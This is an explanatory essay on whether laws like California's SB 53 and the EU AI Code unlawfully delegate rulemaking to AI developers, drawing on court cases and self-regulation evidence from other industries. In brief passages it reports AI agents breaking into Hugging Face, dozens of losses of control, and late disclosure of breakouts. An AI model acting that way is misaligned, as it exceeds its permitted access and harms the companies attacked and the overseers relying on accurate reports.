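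In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States* (1935), the government defended industry codes by arguing that people in an industry knew its problems best, much as legislators now say about AI developers. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that letting trade associations make law for that reason was "unknown to our law". The President had approved the codes, but the Court still struck them down because Congress had told him almost nothing about what a fair code should contain.

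The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let coal producers and miners' representatives set some rules without official approval. If producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every company that had accepted the industry's code had to follow those limits. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. Companies had little choice about accepting the code. A company that refused owed $15 in tax on $100 of coal, compared with $1.50 for one that accepted and complied.

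The president of one coal company, who was also a stockholder, sued to stop it from accepting. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. Chief Justice Hughes wrote separately that the law set no standards for hours or wages and let one group make rules for companies and workers who had not joined the agreement.

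Balkinization's *A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017), a post on a constitutional law blog, points out that the Carter Coal ruling treats delegation as a question of due process, not the separation of powers. This matters for state laws because the federal separation of powers limits what Congress can delegate, but not what the California Legislature can. The Fourteenth Amendment does require states to respect due process, so a challenger could use the Carter Coal argument against SB 53.

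Congress replaced the coal law with one that put a federal commission in charge of prices. About twenty boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and the commission could approve, reject or change them under standards in the statute. The Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company, an Arkansas producer that had not joined the new code, challenged a 19.5 percent tax on its sales. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law because the commission set the prices and supervised the boards.

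The most recent case concerns telephone subsidies. Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that helps low-income households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company forecasts the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews these figures and sets the share of revenue that carriers owe, which was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC was approving the private company's numbers without real scrutiny.

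The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was enough that the private company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency might rarely change the figures because, for example, it had already discussed them informally or had left the private company little to decide.

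The appeals court had reasoned that two lawful delegations, one to the FCC and one from the FCC to the company, could be unlawful together. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the doctrine that stops agencies from legislating is separate from the one that stops private parties from governing. A critic of the AI laws would therefore struggle to argue that a fairly vague statute and a large role for industry are unconstitutional in combination if each is lawful by itself.

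### Why a company's framework differs from the coal code

To bring SB 53 within Carter Coal, a challenger would need to establish four things:

1. A company's framework has legal force. It does, because a large developer can be fined for breaking it.
2. A private party decides what the framework contains. This is mostly true, since the Legislature chose ten subjects and left the company to decide what to promise on each.
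3. No official can reject the framework for being too weak. This is also true, although the Attorney General could sue over a framework that omits a required subject.
4. The framework governs other people. This is false. Anthropic's framework imposes no duty on OpenAI, and a developer that dislikes a rival's framework can ignore it.

The challenge probably fails without the fourth point. SB 53 looks harder to defend than the laws in *Sunshine* and *Consumers' Research* because it doesn't require official approval, but approval mattered in those cases because figures from private bodies helped determine what other companies had to charge or pay.

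SB 53 also gave developers no new power. Each company could already choose its own safety limits and ignore them when they became inconvenient, and the law takes away some of that freedom. Similarly, if a coal company had announced an eight-hour day for its own mine and a statute had then held it to that promise, the company would not have been legislating for the coal industry.

A framework does affect other people, because the public bears the danger when a company accepts too much risk. But exposing people to danger is different from giving them a legal order. The coal companies in the minority had to change their wages and hours or pay a heavy tax, whereas a developer's framework requires nothing of the public, who can still rely on the general law if the developer causes harm.

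### California's own rule

California courts also apply their own delegation rule, which SB 53 would have to satisfy. The main precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Residents of Alhambra proposed an ordinance requiring the city to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra's council refused to put it to a vote, partly because it would let officials elsewhere set Alhambra's wages.

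The court allowed the proposal. It held that a legislature must itself resolve the "truly fundamental issues" and provide adequate safeguards against abuse. Choosing parity with Los Angeles was the fundamental decision, and finding out each year's wages only carried it out. The safeguard was that Los Angeles, like Alhambra, was an employer with an interest in not overpaying its firefighters. The court said it would intervene only when a legislature had totally abdicated its power. In *Salmon Trollers Marketing Assn. v. Fullerton* (1981), a dispute over fishing rules, the California Court of Appeal repeated essentially the same two requirements.

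In SB 53, the Legislature required developers to disclose their safety plans and keep to them, but it left the companies to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept. People could reasonably disagree about which of these is the fundamental issue, and so about whether the Legislature settled it. A court would probably take the narrower view, that the issue is disclosure and compliance, because legislatures often regulate one part of a problem and leave the rest alone. Nothing in *Kugler* requires a legislature that demands disclosure to set a risk limit as well.

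SB 53 does less well on safeguards. Los Angeles had a financial reason to keep wages reasonable, whereas a developer has a financial reason to keep its safety limits loose. The law requires publication, prohibits false statements and lets the Attorney General sue, but none of these prevents a company from openly adopting a weak limit. A court might not give this weakness much weight, since the safeguards in *Kugler* protected people affected by someone else's decision, while the framework's legal duties fall on the developer that wrote it.

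A challenger's best California precedent is probably *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971). California had let panels dominated by the timber industry write rules for logging on private land. The California Court of Appeal struck down the arrangement because the statute gave the panels no adequate standards. It also held that the arrangement denied due process to "the affected public", although nobody had raised the constitutional issue in the lower court. At least one California court has therefore accepted that industry-written rules can wrong the public as well as competing firms.

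But the timber panels had more power than an AI developer does. They wrote rules for other landowners, and the timber company in *Bayside* argued that state law overrode stricter county ordinances. A developer's framework does not regulate other developers or exempt its author from the general law, so California can still sue OpenAI for public nuisance whatever OpenAI's framework permits. SB 53 would probably survive a challenge, but *Bayside* gives its critics a serious argument.

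### Industry best practices and private verifiers

One of the ten subjects in SB 53 could raise the problem in Carter Coal. A large developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards, and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Suppose five leading developers agree that every frontier model needs a month of outside testing, while a smaller rival thinks two weeks is enough. If the law made the rival adopt the consensus, the five would be regulating a competitor through a rule no official had approved.

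The better reading is that the rival only has to describe what it does about best practices, so it could explain that it considered the one-month rule and rejected it. Judges also have a constitutional reason to prefer this reading, since the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 2025 that courts should read statutes to comply with the Constitution if possible.

The Legislature could later make an outside standard compulsory, but whether that would be legal would depend on who wrote the standard and how much control the state kept. California's Proposition 65, for example, relies on the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, to identify substances that cause cancer. After the agency's findings led the state to list the weedkiller glyphosate, Monsanto sued. The California Court of Appeal rejected Monsanto's claim of unlawful delegation in *Monsanto Co.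 v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018).

A consensus among AI developers would be harder to defend. The cancer agency does not compete with the companies whose products it assesses, and the court held that it was not a private corporation for the purposes of another constitutional limit. California law is stricter about delegating power to private parties. According to *Southern Pac. Transportation Co*, a later case that cites *Kugler*, the Legislature may not give private people "unrestricted authority to make administrative determinations". A state agency could greatly reduce the problem by reviewing the industry's standard against the statute's criteria and adopting it as a public rule.

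California's private verifiers are less open to the charge that they hold lawmaking power, because the state can remove them and their audits under SB 813 are only evidence for a judge or jury. Their role resembles the subordinate role of the coal boards in *Sunshine*, although no official reviews each audit.

The verifier's independence is the weaker point. Under *Kugler*, the Legislature must be able to expect an outside body to do its job reasonably. A verifier paid by the company it assesses might not meet this requirement, but SB 813's independence rules and annual reports probably satisfy it.

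Auditors in Illinois have even less legal power, since they can report that a developer broke its framework but cannot punish it. New York's new AI office raises the more ordinary question of how much guidance a legislature must give a public agency. Courts in each state would also apply their state's constitution.

### The European rule

The leading European case is *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment. The European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but could not hand over wide discretion to make policy or free the private bodies from duties that bound the High Authority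 itself, such as giving reasons for decisions.

The court later applied the rule more flexibly to a public agency. EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. In the 2014 *ESMA* case, the court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review the agency's decisions.

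Two further cases concern privately written standards. *James Elliott* (2016) began when a builder in Ireland sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a building. The court held that it could interpret the relevant harmonised standard as part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and published a reference to it, and products that met it were presumed to meet the related legal requirements.

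In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups wanted free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people need to know what the law requires of them and of others.

The Code would probably survive a challenge under *Meroni*. The independent experts who wrote it had no power to bind anyone. The Commission assessed their work and can replace an inadequate code with common rules. It also decides for itself whether a company has broken the AI Act. The Code does let each provider write its own criteria for acceptable risk, a much wider choice than the scrap-metal bodies had. But a provider makes that choice only for its own models, and the Commission can still find that the result violates Article 55.

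It is less clear whether the Code itself forms part of EU law. Like the standard in *James Elliott*, it exists because a law called for it, and a public authority supervised the work. But following it does not create a presumption of conformity. If judges treated it as EU law, they could settle the meaning of an ambiguous clause, so a company could not insist on its own reading the way OpenAI did with its framework. Anyone can read the Code for free, but access could become a problem when the standards bodies finish the harmonised standard meant to replace it.

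### Whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the third draft of the Code went beyond the Act it was supposed to explain. The draft required providers of the most capable models to get outside assessments of systemic risk before release, but Article 55 requires only evaluation and does not mention independent assessors. Ebers also objected to new copyright duties, such as taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk that other firms' products built on a provider's model would repeatedly infringe copyright.

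Ebers objected that elected legislators had not approved these ideas. He did not claim that the ideas were bad. He expected the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which under EU law may not amend or add to the legislation it implements. He also complained that the drafting had no proper legal procedure, whereas an EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards. Nemitz and Oueslati had almost the opposite concern, that American companies were making the Code too weak. Both complaints could be partly right, because a badly designed process can add duties in one place and remove them in another.

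Defenders of the Code can make a good case for its rules on outside evaluation. The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and one of its recitals, which help courts interpret the binding articles, lists independent external testing as an option alongside internal testing. The Code's drafters could reasonably conclude that developers should not be the only ones to test the most dangerous models. The final Code also allows exceptions to outside evaluation.

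The copyright duties are harder to derive from the text of the Act, which requires a copyright policy without setting out these steps. But a provider can decline to sign that part of the Code, as xAI did, and show that its own policy is adequate.

Later events also weakened the argument. Only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, although Ebers expected an approved Code to create one, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* expected one for signatories once the AI Office found the Code adequate. The 2026 Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which would have made the argument much stronger if used. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had compared this power to one in German labour law, which lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it.

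The objection could come up again in an enforcement case. Suppose Meta, which did not sign the Code, tests a model thoroughly with its own staff and uses no outside evaluators. The Commission could fine Meta if it showed that the testing fell short of Article 55. If its only complaint were that Meta had not followed the Code, Meta could fairly argue that the Commission was enforcing a duty the legislature had never enacted. Mätzler's account of the AI Office's first requests suggests this is a real risk.

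### Why a lawful arrangement can still be unaccountable

Delegation law mainly protects people from having to obey private rules, but the complaint about frontier AI is that companies decide how much danger other people face. A hospital whose computers an AI model could disable cannot vote on the developer's risk threshold or appeal it. The hospital can complain to California's Attorney General if the developer breaks its own framework, but not if the developer follows a framework that is reckless.

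The Federalist Society's *Burgers with a Side of Bias* raises a similar concern about a California law on fast-food restaurants. It argues that the law lets interested parties impose their policies on competitors, and that laws should come from people who answer to the public. SB 53 avoids the complaint about competitors but not the one about accountability. Voters can blame legislators for letting companies set the limits. They have much less influence over the specific limit a company chooses.

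Official approval might satisfy a court without making anyone more accountable. Under *Consumers' Research*, a private recommendation can be lawful even if the agency nearly always accepts it. If California created an office that approved every framework after a quick look, the law would be safer from constitutional challenge, but the companies' limits would be no stricter, and the public might wrongly assume that an expert had examined them. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted an agency that could recognize weak plans and send them back, but courts are unlikely to require that.

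A successful lawsuit against SB 53 could even leave the public worse off. When the court in *Bayside* struck down the industry-written logging rules, stricter county ordinances still applied to the land. But if a court struck down SB 53, developers could again drop their published limits without explanation, and California would have to rely mainly on general laws such as nuisance and unfair competition. People who think SB 53 is too weak would do better to ask the Legislature for public safety standards than to sue.

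## How company-written rules performed in other industries

The best evidence on whether company-written rules work comes from industries where governments have long relied on firms' own plans, risk models or safety checks. In the 1990s, toxic releases fell more at American factories that had to plan how to reduce pollution than at other factories, though the difference later disappeared. German banks that used their own risk models understated their risks. Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

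### Pollution plans in fourteen American states

In the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring manufacturing plants to plan how to reduce their toxic pollution. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from that pollution. Plants also had to file public progress reports, and four states required them to disclose their use of toxic chemicals each year.

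Other states had no such law, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not. She followed just over 31,000 plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants report how much of certain chemicals they release each year. According to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that funded her study, she allowed for differences in other regulation, in the plants themselves and in how much each state's residents cared about the environment.

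Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by "30% more" than other plants, which could mean two things. Suppose plants without a planning law cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 80. If the cut at plants with one was 30 percent larger, their releases fell by 26 tonnes, to 74. If their releases ended up 30 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, they fell to 56. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of regulatory methods, describes the result as a 30 percent reduction in emissions, which fits the second, larger effect. Plants under the planning laws were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

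This is a good result for laws that let plants set their own goals and, at least in Massachusetts, did not require them to carry out their plans. It probably came about because planning showed managers savings they had overlooked. Once a plant knew how to cut pollution cheaply, it had a reason to do so, but a plant facing high costs could finish its plan and change nothing. Stavins and Miller count this as an advantage because the cuts happen where they cost least. It also means a planning law will produce few cuts that firms would rather not pay for.

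*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reports that the difference between plants in states with these laws and plants in other states had disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years. The plants covered by the laws may have used up the cheap improvements or begun to treat the annual plan as paperwork. Or the plants in other states may have caught up, in which case the laws still brought the reductions forward by several years. These explanations have different implications, and the fading alone isn't enough to show which are correct.

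The register can also overstate how much pollution has fallen. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, so it can drop off the register while still polluting. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year, its use of one chemical falls just below the threshold, so it reports only the other, at 495 pounds. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, or by about half. If it still releases 500 pounds of the unreported chemical, its actual releases fall only to 995 pounds, or by 0.5%.

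In Massachusetts, this effect may explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline. It could also put a plant in the wrong quarter of a pollution ranking 45 percent of the time. The federal thresholds applied in every state, so this doesn't mean that 40 percent of Bennear's result is false. The thresholds would bias her comparison only if the planning laws pushed more plants below them than would have fallen below anyway. That seems plausible, because a plant with a plan to use less of a chemical is more likely to fall below the threshold. The laws' true effect may therefore be somewhat smaller than the one she found.

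Bennear's study is the strongest evidence that making firms plan can change what they do. But it concerns routine pollution, which thousands of plants produce every year and report in pounds, so it gives little guidance on rare disasters. It also can't fully separate the effect of planning from that of the public progress reports that came with it. Disclosure by itself may do less. A separate study of chlorine manufacturers, from the same research project, found no sign that having to report releases led plants to adopt cleaner technology or to close older, dirtier facilities.

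### German banks' own estimates of risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to, because capital costs more than deposits. The international Basel II rules took effect in Germany in 2007. They let a bank calculate how much capital it needed by using either standard risk weights or its own models of how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the bank's estimate, the less capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve a model before the bank could use it.

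Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how well this worked. German banks moved to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with other loans made in the same period. On average, the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is a large error when defaults are uncommon. For example, if a bank expected 20 of every 1,000 borrowers to default, an error of that size would mean 25 to 30 did.

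Loans made under the models also had higher default and loss rates than the other loans, although the banks held less capital against them. The financial crisis that began soon after the rules took effect might explain some of the shortfall, but it would have hurt both kinds of loan. The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the estimates given to the regulator implied.

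The *Journal of Finance* version of the study, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), adds that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not follow. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones, probably because complex models are worth building only for banks with many loans.

Supervisors had approved these models in advance, so approval does not guarantee that a model is accurate. A supervisor can check that a model uses sensible methods and past data, but cannot easily tell a slightly optimistic estimate from an accurate one until borrowers start to default. By then the bank has made the loans and may have too little capital to cover the losses.

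After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, the international body that writes these rules, kept the models and added more complicated requirements. Behn and colleagues doubted that more complexity would help and argued for simpler, more transparent rules. In December 2017 the committee moved partway toward such rules. It stopped banks from using the most advanced type of model for loans to large companies. It also set a floor on total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs. A bank's models may not reduce that figure below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach would require €10 billion of capital, a bank using models would still need at least €7.25 billion. The European Union began to phase in the floor in 2025 and will finish in 2030.

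The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risks, even if supervisors never find the error. However, a bank whose capital requirement is still well above the floor has the same reason to understate its risks as before.

The study covers one country and one type of rule, and a bank's risk estimates affect its finances more directly than most firms' estimates do. The result should apply best where a company's own measurement of a risk determines how much it must spend on controlling that risk, and less well to a plan that the company has no particular reason to distort.

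### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees to do part of the work. The manufacturer still pays these employees, but they decide on the FAA's behalf whether designs and test results meet federal rules. An FAA office supervises the unit and decides which questions to keep for its own staff.

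The 737 MAX case mainly concerns who checks compliance, because Boeing did not write the safety rules for the plane. But Boeing's engineers supplied many of the assumptions used in the compliance checks, such as how quickly a pilot would respond to a fault, and a wrong assumption could make a dangerous design look acceptable.

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. It had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.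 In March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation in which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records. It blames the plane's two fatal crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by the company's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. The committee found that MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, did not meet its design requirements, and that the project's chief engineer approved it without fully understanding it. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result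 as catastrophic.

The committee particularly criticised the delegation. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's complaint about "conflicted representation", in which people paid by Boeing were supposed to represent the FAA. The head of the delegated unit was also a Boeing vice president. The committee also described a "culture of concealment", in which Boeing withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Without knowing what the software could do, the FAA would have struggled to decide whether its own staff should examine it.

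Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, but the committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The rules and the checks had both failed, so better checking of the same rules might not have prevented the crashes.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it:

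- The FAA must approve the individual employees whom a maker of large airliners chooses for its unit.
- Before it delegates work on a critical new design feature, the FAA must review the underlying assumptions, including those about how pilots will respond.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.
- Managers who interfere with the employees in the unit can face penalties.

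These changes match the failures quite closely, but the employees still work for the manufacturer, and the FAA still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad assumption.

The case is weaker evidence against delegation than the number of deaths suggests. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and nobody can compare the MAX with an identical aircraft that only government engineers had certified. The FAA also missed its own chances to prevent the crashes. A mechanic had fitted a badly refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft, and the crew of its previous flight had not recorded how they overcame the same fault. The investigation shows how delegated checking can fail but not how often, and flying became much safer during the decades when American regulators relied on manufacturers' staff.

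### Which firms keep a promise to police themselves

In the three cases, governments either imposed duties on companies or handed work over to them. Firms can also promise to regulate themselves. Such a promise is easy to make, so *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether facilities that made one went on to comply better with the law. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. The facilities made their promises under a federal policy that reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations.

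Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely inspected both them and their competitors, perhaps because complying then put them at less of a disadvantage.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if they had made it without a specific threat of sanctions. A manager who promises reform under threat may only want to end the threat. Penalties can still be useful, since the firms that followed through were often under heavy inspection, and inspection has little force if it can't lead to penalties. These findings suggest that steady, general enforcement does more for self-regulation than pressing one firm for a promise after it gets into trouble.

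Facilities with poor compliance records were also much less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a useful way to draw on firms' good intentions where they exist, but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Regulators did not assign inspections or promises at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of facility that attracted inspectors. Because the government set the law's requirements, the study shows when firms will police themselves against a public standard, but it is weaker evidence about firms that also write the standard.

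### When company-written rules worked

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between the better and worse results: measurable outcomes, inspectors who can check them, a credible penalty, and firms that outsiders can compare. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so the list is a judgement based on a few very different cases.

Measurement helped most when the results came early enough for someone to act on them. The pollution register gave a figure every year. Loan defaults are just as easy to count, but they came after the banks had set their capital. For aircraft, the outcome that matters is a crash, which comes too late to prevent the harm. Two Dutch taxes on water pollution also show the value of measurement, although neither relied on company-written rules. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes a tax on industrial discharges that cut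 pollution by over 90 percent and a tax on farm manure that largely failed. Industry had better monitoring technology, fewer polluters and a more effective regulator than farming did.

This condition complicates the theory but doesn't contradict it. Coglianese and Lazer favour planning laws where harm is hard to measure, and the economic model that Stavins and Miller describe leads to the same conclusion. A government that can't measure a risk may have no better option than to make firms plan, but it will then struggle to find out whether the planning works. In the model, planning laws do best where careful planning reliably reduces the risk, and for a new technology there may be little evidence that it does.

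Inspectors also need to know enough to disagree with a company. When New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with general performance standards, builders tried cheaper materials, and neither they nor the regulators had the experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, which put thousands of buildings at risk of collapse. The German supervisors and the FAA had formal powers over the companies but lacked the knowledge or information to use them well.

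Offshore drilling would be a good test of whether approval helps, because countries treat it differently, but serious accidents are so rare that a result may take decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 workers in 1988, the United Kingdom required companies to write a safety plan for each facility and get an official to approve it. Norway has companies work out their plans with unions and the regulator, but does not require approval. The United States made an industry body's recommended practices compulsory after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, and later added independent auditors. Bennear judged in 2015 that it was still too early to measure how well these systems worked.

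Whether a penalty deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking or bending the rule. The German banks understated their risks most where doing so saved them the most. A fine would have to exceed that saving by enough to make up for the chance that nobody notices. The capital floor instead reduced how much banks could save by understating their risks.

Comparing firms makes all of this easier. Stavins and Miller suggest that annual progress reports helped because people could use them to rank the plants in an industry. The plants could use different equipment, as long as they reported the same chemicals in the same units. Researchers also exposed the German banks by comparing how similar loans performed under different rules. Comparison was less useful for the 737 MAX, because very few companies build large airliners and each design is different.

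For frontier developers, the penalties are the easiest condition to check, because anyone can compare the maximum fines in the laws with a company's revenue. People can also find out how many qualified staff the EU's AI Office employs and, from 2028, who carries out the Illinois audits. The developers build similar products, but each sets its own risk tiers, so outsiders can compare the developers properly only by running the same tests on every model. Outcomes are the hardest to check. Regulators can count incidents, such as the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, and record test scores, but nobody yet knows how well either predicts a catastrophe.

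## Arguments for and against building law on company frameworks

Frontier developers had written safety plans at a time when governments had almost no rules of their own for the same risks. Supporters of SB 53 think legislators were right to start from those plans, make them binding and tighten the law as they learned more. Their case has four premises:

1. The companies hold most of the knowledge that anyone needs to manage these risks.
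2. Fixed technical rules would soon be out of date.
3. A promise that the state can enforce is better than one a company can drop whenever it likes.
4. Disclosure gives legislators the evidence they need for stricter rules later.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make this case most fully in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should carry out SB 53, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma because companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),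 John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also thinks legislators should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed technical rules can't keep pace with AI.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs, according to the report's disclosures. Michael Chen, from the writing group, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, and their new jobs don't make its arguments wrong. But the report makes the best case for trusting the companies, and two of its contributors now work for them, so its premises deserve a close look.

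### Whether only the companies know enough

Governments can hire experts too. The EU's AI Office has a scientific adviser and can consult 60 outside specialists. Outsiders have also already done some of the hardest work. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies' own knowledge has gaps. OpenAI took days to connect that attack to its own testing. Developers have often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* (2026).

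Supporters of the companies reply that officials would do worse. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that people who want licences or audits compare real companies with an ideal government, even though real governments lack technical staff and react slowly. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas writes in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that outsiders need access to enough computing power to do the research that would hold the companies to account.

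Recent American experience supports some of this pessimism. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball, who used to work in the Trump White House, writes that the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired him within days. The rest of the center's staff reportedly spent much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model under a stop-work order. But this was a political failure, since a qualified person was available and took the job.

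*Nirvana AI Governance* also predicts that market pressure will make AI systems safer, especially where users can see the improvement. That seems right for improvements such as a chatbot giving fewer wrong answers. But users can't see whether a developer has made a catastrophe less likely, so the market rewards developers much less for that work.

A developer usually knows better than any official how to test whether its own model could help someone build a biological weapon, but it has no special knowledge of how large a risk of an attack the public should accept.

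### Whether flexible rules only get weaker

SB 53 contains a good example of a fixed rule that will age, which is its own computing threshold. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Efficiency here means how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Over four years that would be three doublings, so a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many:

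10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

Its developer would then fall outside SB 53. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold every year, but the Legislature has to pass it. A statute that set a number like this for every test and safeguard would need constant amendment.

But companies can also use flexibility to lower their standards, as they did when they weakened their promises to pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that SB 53 lets a company discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. ARI adds that nothing in the law stops a company from saying, in effect, that it does nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers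 in a model already on the market.

Supporters have a fair point that a company must be able to correct a bad threshold without waiting for the Legislature, but a public minimum doesn't have to be written into a statute. ARI wants an agency that can set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best of the companies' practices, and that can change which models and incidents the law covers. The agency could revise a minimum every year and leave companies free to choose how to meet it. The second premise therefore supports keeping test procedures out of legislation, but it is a weak reason to have no minimum.

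### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise in its framework that outside testers will finish their work before every release. It expects the promise to win it goodwill worth $200,000. It also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will break the promise under competitive pressure and pay SB 53's maximum penalty. The expected cost of making the promise is:

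0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250,000

The company does better by leaving the testing promise out of its framework. A higher penalty strengthens that incentive, because at $10 million the expected cost rises to $2.5 million. If the law itself required the testing, a higher penalty would instead give the company more reason to test, since it could no longer avoid the penalty by promising less. So legislators who raise the fines in a law like SB 53 without also setting minimum requirements could end up with weaker frameworks.

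It isn't clear how often companies reason this way, since reputation and the European Code give them reasons to be specific. The weakening of pause pledges is poor evidence that fines were to blame, because the companies cited competition as the reason, and Anthropic's pledge was in a policy that SB 53 may not cover. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave companies reason both to write more clearly and to write less. Anthropic's decision to keep a binding framework and a separate voluntary policy looks more like the behaviour in the example, though nobody outside the company knows why it divided its commitments between the two as it did.

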